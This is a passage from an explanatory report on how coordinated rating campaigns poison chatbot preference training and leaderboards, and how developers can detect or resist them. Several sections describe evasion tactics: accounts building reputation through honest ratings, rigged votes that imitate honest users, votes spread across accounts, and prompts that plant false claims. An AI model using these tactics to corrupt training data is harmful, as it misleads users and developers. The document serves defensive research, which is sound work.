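The March change prevents one easy form of coordinated voting. Members of a Discord community could previously vote on videos that other people had requested, so a group could all vote on the same contest. Now each vote requires its own prompt. A chatbot company could apply the same rule to shared conversations by accepting ratings only from the user who asked the question.

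Arena made the May change to collect more votes, but it may also make manipulation harder. The site converts 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two random models, and an attacker can't choose which ones. The extra honest votes also increase the number of false votes needed to move a model in the rankings. Arena had to correct two biases that the conversions introduced. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if the same company had made the model used earlier in the chat.

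The January clean-up changed the rankings only slightly. This could mean that there was little manipulation, or that the filters missed it. Arena doesn't say how many votes it removes as suspicious or how many an account can cast. In its FAQ, it invites people to vote as often as they like, which suggests that any limit is too high for ordinary users to notice.

Dishonest votes on Arena could eventually change a model as well as a ranking. In October 2026, Arena described a method for improving image generators that it had trained on 5 million of its users' votes. Its policy also lets it share conversation data with companies that test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. A developer that trains on votes from Arena or another outside source relies on that source's controls, so it should ask which votes the source removed before sharing the data.

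## Checking whether raters are reliable

A campaign of 240 real people with ordinary accounts would get past most controls on logins, bots and rating limits. The developer can still check the ratings it receives and give less weight to raters who seem unreliable. Reliability is how closely a rater's judgements match the correct or generally accepted ones, and the developer has to estimate it from past ratings.

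Staff can check ratings of answers about the Arden kettle against its manual. But for most questions they can only compare raters with each other, which is risky when many of the raters may belong to a coordinated campaign.

### Questions with known answers

The simplest check is to give raters a question whose answer the developer already knows. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, hired crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to judge chatbot conversations. The researchers mixed in one conversation they had already judged and threw out all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

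A single question is a weak test because someone who clicks at random between two options passes half the time. With five questions, a random clicker gets them all right only 3% of the time, but a careful rater who is right 90% of the time gets them all right only 59% of the time. If the developer allows one mistake, 92% of these careful raters pass, along with 19% of the random clickers.

The developer can have staff check some of the answers that users have already rated, then count how often each account preferred the correct one. This avoids quizzing users, who choose their own questions and would resent a test.

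This catches careless raters much better than it catches campaigners. Someone who wants to change the kettle answer can rate answers about arithmetic and geography honestly and pass. A check on the kettle question itself would expose them, but to write it, staff would need to know the correct answer from the manual, and they could then correct the chatbot directly. The check would still show which accounts gave false ratings, so staff could look at what else those accounts rated.

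### Giving reliable raters more weight

Suppose the developer knows that two raters are right 90% of the time and ten others are right 60% of the time. The two say the kettle doesn't switch itself off, and the ten say it does. A simple majority vote would side with the ten. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) discusses a better rule, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 to be the best possible one when raters make their mistakes independently and their accuracy is known. Each vote gets a weight equal to the log-odds that the rater is right:

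$$w = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the rater's accuracy. A 90% rater gets a weight of 2.20 and a 60% rater gets 0.41. The two 90% raters together outweigh the ten 60% raters, 4.39 to 4.05, but an eleventh 60% rater would raise the other side to 4.46 and reverse the result. Both results are close. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the two 90% raters have a 58% chance of being right against ten opponents and 48% against eleven.

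A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the developer counts their vote as evidence for the opposite answer.

The condition that raters make mistakes independently matters most here. If one person controls all eleven accounts that are 60% accurate and votes the same way with each, the eleven votes provide no more information than one. Their combined weight should be 0.41, but the formula gives 4.46.

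### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The developer usually knows neither the true answers nor how accurate the raters are. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate both together in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were working on patient records, where observers make errors and the true answers are unknown.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simplified version in which each rater $i$ has a single accuracy $p_i$. Once the software has a first guess at the answers, it repeats two steps:

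$$p_i \leftarrow \text{average probability, over the questions, that rater } i \text{ is right}$$

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \leftarrow \prod_{i \text{ said yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\prod_{i \text{ said no}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The second step is the log-odds vote again, written with multiplication instead of addition. It continues until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five people each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, and the software takes the majority answer to each question as its first guess. This example treats each guess as certain to keep the arithmetic short, but the real method uses probabilities.

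| Rater | Agreed with the majority | Weight | Agreed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 7 of 10 |
| D | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 5 of 10 |
| E | 5 of 10 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

C, D and E outvoted A and B on one question. Under the new weights, A and B have a combined weight of 4.4 against 1.8 for the other three, so the software switches to A and B's answer. It then raises its estimates of how reliable A and B are and lowers its estimates for C, D and E. Gao and Zhou keep every estimate slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%, because an estimate that reached either limit could never change again.

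The original method is more detailed. It gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with a separate row for each possible correct rating. This lets it recognise someone who presses thumbs-up on everything, because that person is always right about good answers and always wrong about bad ones.

The method needs several people to judge the same thing, but most chatbot users rate only answers to their own prompts. To use it, the developer would have to group ratings by the claim made in the answer. A thumbs-up for any answer saying that the kettle switches itself off would then count as a "yes" vote, whatever the wording of the prompt. This grouping loses information, since a user may have disliked an answer only for being too long.

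### When the campaign is the majority

Dawid-Skene handles careless raters well even when there are many of them. Gao and Zhou construct a case in which most of the crowd guesses at random. Simple majority voting fails there, but Dawid-Skene still finds the right answers because only the good raters agree with each other.

Colluding accounts agree with each other. Suppose 20 honest people and 30 campaign accounts rate answers on the same five facts about the kettle. Each honest person gets four of the five right, and every campaign account supports the false answer each time. The false answers win the first majority vote, 34 to 16 on average. The software then estimates that the campaign accounts are right 100% of the time and the honest raters 20%. An estimate of 20% gives an honest rater a weight of −1.39, so each honest vote for a true answer now counts towards the false one.

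More rounds of the calculation won't fix this, because the ratings fit exactly as well if you reverse every answer and replace every accuracy $p$ with $1-p$. The software needs another rule for choosing between the two versions, and Gao and Zhou choose the one in which the average rater is right more than half the time. In the kettle example, the average accuracy is 68% in the false version and 32% in the true one, so their rule gives the wrong result.

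The damage can also spread to other topics if the developer keeps one reliability score per account. Honest raters' scores fall because they disagreed with the campaign, and their ratings then count for less on those topics too.

Ratings from elsewhere can prevent this if the honest raters have a record and the campaign accounts don't. Suppose earlier ratings show that the 20 honest people are about 80% accurate, and they split 16 to 4 in favor of the true answer on one kettle question. If the software weights each vote by the natural log-odds of the rater's accuracy, the true answer leads by 16.6. The 30 campaign accounts can overturn that lead only if the software rates each of them about 64% accurate or higher. New accounts wouldn't have a record that justifies this, but accounts that had rated honestly on other topics would.

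A campaign may do harm before its raters are a majority. The simulation in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) had 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. A maximum-likelihood method, from the same family as Dawid-Skene, stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the workers, though its results varied more between runs as their number grew. Weighted voting did worse, becoming less accurate than a plain majority vote at around 30% saboteurs.

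*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports a more hopeful result. Its method looks for raters whose answers don't fit the Dawid-Skene model, even if those raters coordinate. In principle, it can work when all but $K^2$ of the raters are adversaries, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. With two labels, that means up to 96 adversaries among 100 raters. But the actual limit depends on what else the defender knows, and the analysis assumes that adversaries ignore how honest raters answer.

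A few trusted checks are a more dependable solution. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who can personally check a small number of items. An unknown share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, and the others may do anything. They prove that the manager can pick out almost all the good items, with at most a share $\epsilon$ of bad ones among them, and that the work doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of ratings needed are

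$$\text{from the manager: } \frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{from each rater: } \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of items that are good. If half the items are good, half the raters are reliable and the manager accepts 10% bad items, the formulas give 200 and 160,000. The missing factors make these very rough, but a team could check 200 answers, while no ordinary user will rate 160,000. A chatbot developer can't rely on this guarantee, then, but can still borrow the idea of having staff settle a few answers on the topics that matter most.

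### Reputation built over time

A developer can keep a running reputation for each account instead of judging raters afresh in every training run. *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2014) found that even very inaccurate estimates of crowd workers' reputations improved results a lot. But it also found that advanced methods that infer all the answers jointly could perform extremely badly when some workers were adversaries.

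*WorkerRep* (2020), a design for a crowdwork platform, lists common ways to abuse a reputation system. One is the re-entry attack, in which a user with a bad reputation opens a new account. Giving ratings from new accounts little weight helps defend against this, but it also limits the influence of honest newcomers.

One common way to estimate a rater's accuracy is to start every account with one imaginary correct rating and one imaginary wrong one. A new account then has an estimated accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero, so a user gains no influence by opening a new one. If the account's first eight ratings are all correct, the estimate rises to nine out of ten and the weight to 2.20.

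Patient organisers can earn that reputation by having their accounts rate honestly first. At the invented price of one cent per action used earlier, eight honest ratings from each of 240 accounts would cost about $19. One false kettle rating after 50 correct ones lowers an account's record from 100% to just 98%, and only if somebody discovers that the rating was false. Requiring a reputation mainly makes organisers start earlier, which gives staff more time to notice them.

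Attackers can also exploit the weighting. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes attacks on systems that estimate numbers from workers' answers and give some workers more weight than others. When 10% of the workers were malicious, they could greatly increase the errors in the final estimates. One of the two proposed defences, a median of weighted averages, limited the damage by reducing the influence of any one group.

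### Experiments with helpers and trolls

Ju and colleagues ran an early experiment on a chatbot-like system that learns from both honest users, whom they called helpers, and malicious ones, whom they called trolls. They trained a small program, with 128 million parameters, to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users in the training data were trolls, and each user supplied about ten labelled messages.

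To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts. They trained a model on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. They treated a label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. They could then remove the suspicious labels, all labels from users with too many suspicious ones, or both. The table gives the final program's error rate for two kinds of troll. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels, while "gaslight" trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and always marked them as safe.

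| Treatment | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 8% | 5% |

With no trolls, the error rate was 4%. Checking both users and labels worked best against ordinary trolls, who can be identified over several ratings. Removing whole users worked less well on its own because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels.

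The gaslight trolls are more like a kettle campaign. No helper submitted hard messages like theirs, so the data had no correct labels to compare with the trolls' labels, and all three filters in the table made the program worse. A campaign would have the same advantage if it supplied nearly all the ratings on an obscure product.

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 messages that the public had sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3. Scores that took all of a user's messages into account again identified bad messages more accurately than scores based on each message alone. But these messages had no ratings, so the result is evidence about rude or nonsensical users, not dishonest raters.

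Later research has used rater reliability in preference training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied a Dawid-Skene method to 10,461 comparisons by 227 people and gave less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed. After DPO training with this weighting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 46.6% of its contests on a set of difficult prompts, up from 43.7% with ordinary DPO. The Qwen2.5 model's win rate on the same test fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

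The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had rated very little, because there were too few ratings to judge them by. Most chatbot users would also have too few. The study's second dataset had no rater IDs, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list instead. This still improved most of the results, but it couldn't show which accounts were working together. The researchers tested the method on ordinary disagreement, not on collusion.

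### A test for improbable voting

A developer can also ask whether an account votes in a way that an honest person plausibly would. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, the study of Chatbot Arena discussed earlier, sets out a likelihood test for this. The defender uses past votes to estimate how often honest users make each choice, then calculates

$$T = -2 \ln \big[P(x_1)\,P(x_2)\cdots P(x_n)\big]$$

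where $P(x_i)$ is the probability that an honest user would cast the account's $i$-th vote. A higher $T$ means a less likely set of votes. To judge whether $T$ is unusually high, the defender simulates many honest voters and counts how many score at least as high. The researchers flagged an account if fewer than 1% did.

Suppose honest users choose the false answer, B, 20% of the time on each of ten questions about kettles. A typical honest account chooses B twice, which gives a $T$ of 10.0. An account that chooses B nine times has a $T$ of 29.4.

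| Times the account chose B, out of 10 | Share of honest accounts choosing B at least that often |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 0.64% |
| 9 | 0.0004%, or about 1 in 238,000 |

The 1% threshold therefore flags accounts that chose B six times or more. An account could choose B five times without being flagged, but its five true votes would cancel its five false ones. Honest votes on other topics hide false votes much better, because they don't support the true kettle answer, so the team should test an account's votes on each topic separately.

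Like the bot detector discussed earlier, a test with a 1% threshold could wrongly flag 10,000 of a million honest raters. Because votes come in whole numbers, the actual rate of false flags in this example is 0.64%, or about 6,400 people. A campaign could cast 240 false votes by using 24 accounts ten times each. Even if the test caught all 24, they would make up less than 0.4% of the flagged accounts.

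The test can't detect ten accounts that cast one vote each, because one honest vote in five goes to B and a single vote for B is therefore normal. Limiting each account to one rating per question makes a campaign more expensive, but it also encourages attackers to spread their votes across accounts in this way. If nine of the ten accounts choose B, their combined votes are as improbable as those of the single account that chose B nine times, but the developer can only see this by knowing which accounts to group.

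### Finding accounts that act together

The team has to group accounts using information other than their votes, and only then look at how each group voted. If it grouped the accounts that chose B, honest raters would look coordinated simply because they gave the same answer. In the kettle example, 80 of the 400 honest raters chose the false answer, and any ten of them would look like a conspiracy.

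Timing is one such source of information. If honest people submit 400 kettle comparisons a year, about eight arrive each week, and 240 extra ones in a single week would be easy to see. A news story about kettles could cause the same surge, but about 80% of the honest users it brought in should still choose the true answer, unless the story was wrong. A campaign that spread the 240 ratings over a year would add fewer than five a week and might go unnoticed.

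Shared targets are harder for a campaign to avoid. Two strangers might both rate an answer about the Arden kettle, but they are unlikely to both rate answers about the same five obscure products. Similar prompts are a third, weaker clue, since rewording can hide the similarity. Accounts that share several of these signs deserve more attention than those that share only one.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. Among 100,000 honest groups, about 1,000 would fall below a 1% threshold by chance. To reduce these false alarms, the team can divide the threshold by the number of groups, which lowers it to one in ten million. Nine out of ten votes for B would no longer count as suspicious, but 18 out of 20 would, since the chance of that is about 3 in 100 billion. Larger groups are easier to detect with confidence, so group tests should work best against the campaigns that can do the most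 damage.

*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, describes a system that clusters similar workers and then uses questions with known answers to decide which clusters are Sybil groups. According to the survey, the system was accurate and cheap in experiments with several attackers. A chatbot team could do much the same by grouping accounts by timing and targets, then checking the answer each group favours against the manual.

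The fake Twitter accounts described earlier are some evidence that coordination can reveal fake accounts. Fake reviews resemble ratings more closely, because both reward a group for supporting one product. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) notes that buyers have commissioned fake reviews on crowdwork sites, and that colluding workers can defeat majority voting. These reviewers are separate people with separate accounts, so each may look genuine, and a shared target may be the only sign connecting them. None of this research used chatbot ratings.

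### Attackers who imitate honest users

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues tested several of these defences on a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena. In their simplest attack, the attacker voted for one model whenever it appeared and abstained otherwise. To counter this, the researchers discarded the next 200 votes from any account that made the same choice many times in a row. Even when accounts could repeat a choice 100 times before losing votes, this removed about 80% of the attack's gain.

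This result probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. The attacker stood out because people visit Arena to vote and seldom abstain a hundred times in a row. Most chatbot users rarely rate anything, so an account that rates one answer about kettles and leaves a hundred others unrated looks ordinary.

The researchers also tried the likelihood test on a more efficient attack, which votes in every contest. The leaderboard calculates all the models' scores together, so even a vote between two other models can change the rank of the attacker's favourite. The test caught the basic version of this attack. When the attacker cast about 20% of their votes as an honest user would, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain in the rankings.

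A third defence discarded surprising votes regardless of which account cast them, such as votes for a model whose chance of winning, based on past results, was below 30%. The two attacks that involved voting in every contest still raised the target model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. On the kettle question, where honest people choose the false answer, B, only 20% of the time, a similar filter would delete every vote for B. That would stop the campaign, but it would also prevent ratings from correcting a majority that was wrong.

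The leaderboard study suggests catching imitators by publishing slightly altered rankings. An attacker who copies them will vote differently from honest users, who judge the answers themselves. Larger alterations make attackers easier to detect but the leaderboard less accurate. A chatbot developer has an easier option, because it doesn't need to publish how people rate answers. A campaigner would then have to guess what normal rating looks like, although rating honestly on topics outside the campaign would be a good guess.

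### When honest people disagree

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, measured how much bad votes distort a chatbot ranking if nobody removes them. They replaced some of the votes in a public set of 55,000 from Chatbot Arena. When 10% of the votes were random, as if from people who didn't care, two of the three models they followed moved five places, one up and one down. When 10% were dishonest votes for a chosen model, that model rose from 21st to 17th in one test, from 39th to 28th in another and from 36th to 29th in a third.

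Comparing raters with each other seems like a natural way to find such votes. Zhao and colleagues tested how well careful people agree by recruiting four motivated computer science students, who had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. The students compared answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities including reasoning and writing style.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 100 when they always agree. It ranged from −12 to 27 across the different pairs of models and qualities. A filter that removed raters for disagreeing with others would therefore have removed conscientious people, because it couldn't have distinguished them from careless or dishonest ones. Zhao and colleagues add that attackers could deliberately hide among such questions. They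 suggest comparing users' overall judgements of the models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about the models overall.

A serious objection to every method in this section that scores people by agreement is that it may silence honest minorities. Suppose Arden redesigns its kettle so that it does switch itself off. The first owners of the new version will say so, and the majority, who remember the old one, will disagree. A Dawid-Skene calculation would mark the new owners as unreliable because they reported the change before most people knew about it. The same could happen to people in one country who own a different version from everyone else.

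*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found disagreement among raters reflects who they are and isn't just random error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed people who answered inconsistently from two collections of ratings. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

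Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that many ratings never reflected a real preference, and they may be right. But without an established standard for what counts as harmful, it is hard to prove that the filtered result is better, and whoever sets the filter greatly influences what the model learns.

The objection is much stronger for some questions than for others. If a manual, a law or a calculation can settle the answer, a developer can score raters against that instead of against the majority, though someone has to keep the source up to date. On matters of taste or politics, a low agreement score is poor evidence of dishonesty, so a developer would do better to look only for signs of coordination. Those signs can be misleading too, since people who share a language or a cause may arrive at the same time and hold the same opinion.

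The developer can limit the harm by setting suspicious ratings aside instead of deleting them. If the new kettle owners turn out to be right, staff can then restore their ratings and reliability scores. The developer can also check whether the filter removes far more ratings from some languages or regions than from others.

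## Training so that a coordinated minority counts for less

Some false ratings will get past the checks on accounts and raters. The developer can still limit their effect by choosing which ratings to train on, capping the weight of each source, or changing the calculation that turns ratings into model updates.

Researchers have tested several such calculations, mostly on small models and often against an attacker who reverses existing labels. The data choices described first are only proposals. Hillel and colleagues measured how well the ratings attack works but didn't test any defence against it.

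### Choosing which ratings to use

In the MIT attack, the campaigner's prompt contains the false claim, so a thumbs-up shows only that the campaigner liked a sentence they had supplied. Software could discard a rating when the prompt already states the claim made in the answer.

Developers have reason to screen prompts even when there is no coordinated campaign. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real chat log in which a user praised answers the model gave after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety rules. Training on that praise would make harmful answers more likely.

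However, many honest prompts also contain the answer. Someone might paste in the Arden kettle's manual and ask for a summary, and their rating would help the model learn to summarise. The developer could keep ratings of summaries and edits, but the filter couldn't easily distinguish a real manual from a fake one.

A more direct check is to remove the user's framing and ask the current model the plain question several times. If the campaign's prompt produces the false answer half the time and the plain question produces it once in 50 tries, the prompt is causing the false answer, and the developer can drop the rating. An honest user who asked plainly would pass this check. The check requires several extra answers per rating, so it makes most sense on topics that someone has a reason to manipulate.

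The developer should not attach the user's label to the plain question, because in the MIT study, false answers paired with the plain question manipulated the chatbot far more effectively than ratings on the campaigner's own prompts did.

The developer can also show the plain question and both answers to randomly chosen users. Campaigners can't choose to take part, as they can with ordinary ratings. If 240 of a million users belong to the campaign, a random panel of 100 has only about a 2.4% chance of including one. Most people on the panel won't know the Arden kettle, so this works better for questions that ordinary users can judge or look up. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies the harder case where the learner gets one label per item and can't repeat the query to remove a false one.

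Finally, the developer could keep disputed facts out of preference training. The model would still learn tone, length and format from ratings, while staff checked factual complaints against a source. This would protect the kettle answer, but a filter for factual questions might miss insecure code, which had the strongest open-ended results in the MIT study. Users are often the first to notice a factual error, so they would need another way to report it.

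### Capping weights

A cap on each account does little against a campaign with hundreds of accounts, so the developer could also cap groups of accounts that seem to act together. In the kettle example, adding 240 false comparisons to 400 honest ones produces a tie. If the team identifies the campaign accounts as one group and limits each group to 10% of the weight on a question, the 240 comparisons count as about 44, and the false answer's share falls from 50% to 28%.

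The cap fails if the accounts look like four separate groups with 60 comparisons each, because each group then has only 9.4% of the total. It also reduces the weight given to honest people who happen to look connected.

Capping the total weight of a topic's ratings limits how far they can move the model, but it doesn't change which answer has more support. Raising $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the original model, has a similar effect on every topic. In the earlier DPO example with 60% support for the false answer, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower that answer's final probability from 94% to 36%, but it would also weaken the effect of honest corrections.

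The choice of training method may also matter. Theoretical work by Nika and colleagues suggests that when an attacker wants behaviour far from the original model's, a model trained with DPO tends to stay closer to the original than one trained through a reward model. This probably wouldn't help much in the kettle example, because the model already gives the false answer 20% of the time.

### Correcting for random errors

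Honest raters make mistakes, and several training methods try to allow for them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded choice has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being the reverse of the true one, and that $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat L_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

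where $L(a,b)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair in which the rater preferred $a$ to $b$. The formula subtracts part of the loss that the opposite choice would have given.

To see why this works, suppose the true choice is A over B. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. When you average the corrected loss over both cases, the terms in $L(B,A)$ cancel and the rest is

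$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L(A,B) = L(A,B)$$

So training on many noisy labels gives the same loss, on average, as training on correct ones.

The price is that the developer needs more data. For a simplified model that scores answers by adding up weighted features, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap between the trained model and the best one is at most on the order of

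$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. This also requires the comparisons to cover the possible answers well. Keeping the same accuracy takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much when 20% of labels are wrong and 25 times as much when 40% are.

The method did well in experiments with random errors. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons, each with a 40% chance that its label was reversed. A separate program scored the reviews, giving the most positive ones a score near 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 on the same noisy data and 0.99 on clean data. A version for reward models scored 0.94, compared with 0.78 without the correction.

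### Why a campaign defeats the correction

A campaign aims all its false ratings at one question, so the error rate there can be very high while the overall rate hardly changes. If a developer collects a million comparisons and 20% of the honest labels are wrong, 400 false ratings about the kettle raise the overall error rate by about 0.03 percentage points, so the developer would still set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2.

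On a single question, using the corrected loss is equivalent to replacing the false answer's recorded share of the comparisons, $s$, with $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the result for the kettle example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Comparisons about the kettle | Recorded share for the false answer | Share after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 400 honest | 20% | 0% |
| 400 honest, 240 false | 50% | 50% |
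| 400 honest, 400 false | 60% | 67% |

If all raters are honest, the correction removes their mistakes completely. Once the campaign has a majority, the correction strengthens the campaign's effect, because the formula treats the smaller side as random error. The campaign still needs 240 false ratings to tie.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that reversed labels push the model in the wrong direction harder under their loss than under ordinary DPO. At the start of training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, each label pushes 67% harder. This does no harm on average if most labels on each question are right, but a campaign can make most of the labels on a question wrong.

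The risk is greatest when a campaign supplies every rating on an oddly worded prompt. Under ordinary DPO, a rating's push on the model weakens as the model learns the preferred answer. Under the corrected loss with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it never falls below a third of the push that ordinary DPO gives a label that strongly contradicts the model. The model therefore keeps moving towards the false answer until the developer stops training.

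Tests with random errors can also make a system look safer than it is. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped labels at random before training two reward models. The researchers had to swap about 16% of the labels to halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for an 86-million-parameter model, and 33% for a 2-billion-parameter one. A developer who saw only this result might dismiss a few hundred false ratings in a million as harmless.

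### Assuming deliberate tampering

Some methods are designed for an attacker who can choose which data to corrupt. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect all the comparisons and alter up to a share $\varepsilon$ of them, including the answers as well as the labels. The developer has to know $\varepsilon$ or set an upper limit on it.

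Their method fits the reward model only to the comparisons it can explain best:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \; \max_{|S| = (1-\varepsilon)N} \; \sum_{i\in S} \log P_\theta(o_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, $N$ is the number of comparisons, $S$ is the set of comparisons the software keeps, and $P_\theta(o_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice $o_i$ in comparison $x_i$. Finding the best set exactly is hard, so the software alternates between keeping the comparisons whose recorded choices are most probable under the current model and refitting the model to them. In the researchers' general design, the last stage takes all the reward models that remain plausible and selects the behaviour with the best worst-case result across them.

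This trimming helps when honest ratings outnumber false ones on the topic. If the campaign adds 100 false comparisons about the kettle, the true answer leads by 320 to 180. A model fitted to these comparisons gives votes for the false answer a lower probability, so the software would discard those votes first. If the campaign adds 400, the false answer leads by 480 to 320, and the software would discard the honest votes first.

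Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how far the result can fall short of the best possible behaviour. If the comparisons cover every kind of answer well, the limit grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the share of comparisons that are corrupted. Under other conditions on the data, it grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. If the attacker alters one comparison in 10,000, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is 0.1. More data doesn't lower the limits if the corrupted share stays the same.

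The limits also grow with the number of features the reward model uses. The limit with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ has a factor of the number of features to the power 1.5, which is 8,000 for 400 features. With a factor that large, the limit may exceed the largest possible shortfall and so guarantee nothing.

Even a much tighter limit might not protect the kettle answer, because the limit applies to average performance over all prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks about the Arden kettle and each answer earns between 0 and 1 points. A chatbot that always gets this question wrong loses at most 0.00001 points on average, so the guarantee could hold even if the campaign succeeded completely.

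### A defence from October 2026

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* takes another approach to trimming. The defender doesn't try to work out which labels are false. For each comparison, the software calculates how much reversing the label would change the training update:

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l) \rVert$$

where $\psi$ is the list of features describing an answer to prompt $x_i$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers. The score is the same whichever answer the rater chose, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the label. If the defender expects at most $K$ false labels, the software removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores (hard trimming) or gives them less weight (soft trimming).

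The training update has a proven limit on how far it can differ from that of ordinary DPO on clean data. One part of the limit accounts for the honest data that trimming loses, and another for the false labels that remain. The limit holds only if $K$ is at least the actual number of false labels, but setting $K$ higher than necessary discards more honest data.

The test used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 48,000 labels (30%) reversed. The trained model had 384 adjustable numbers and chose among written answers that a small language model had turned into features, so it wasn't a full chatbot. The table shows how far each trained model was from one trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence over 100 possible answers per prompt.

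| Attack | No trimming | Hard trimming | Soft trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the labels with the highest scores | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steer the model towards chosen behaviour | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

The 88% reduction from hard trimming in the first row comes from an unusually favourable test. The attacker reversed the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores, and the defender removed the same 48,000, so no false labels were left.

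The second row is a better guide to a deliberate attack because the attacker used a method from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that selects reversals whose combined effect steers training towards a chosen result. All three models in that row were also trained with a penalty for moving far from their starting parameters. Hard trimming reduced the damage by a further 9.3% and soft trimming by a further 4.9%.

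In tests on three datasets, trimming combined with this penalty did better than ordinary DPO when the attacker reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, discarding honest data and restricting training could do more harm than good. A rating campaign would probably supply far less than 20% of a large chatbot's ratings, so trimming the whole dataset could make the chatbot worse without protecting the question the campaign targets.

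### Comparing groups by their median

A developer can also divide raters into groups, calculate each group's support for the true answer, and use the median. Suppose support in five groups is 80%, 80%, 78%, 82% and 0%, and the attacker controls the last group. The mean is 64%, but the median is still 80%. The table shows what happens if the attacker controls more groups.

| Groups the attacker controls | Support for the true answer | Mean | Median |
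|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 80%, 78%, 82%, 0% | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 80%, 80%, 78%, 0%, 0% | 47.6% | 78% |
| 3 | 80%, 80%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 32% | 0% |

If the attacker controls two of the five groups, the mean already gives them a majority, but the median hardly moves. If they control three, they determine the median completely. An honest minority also has little effect on the median.

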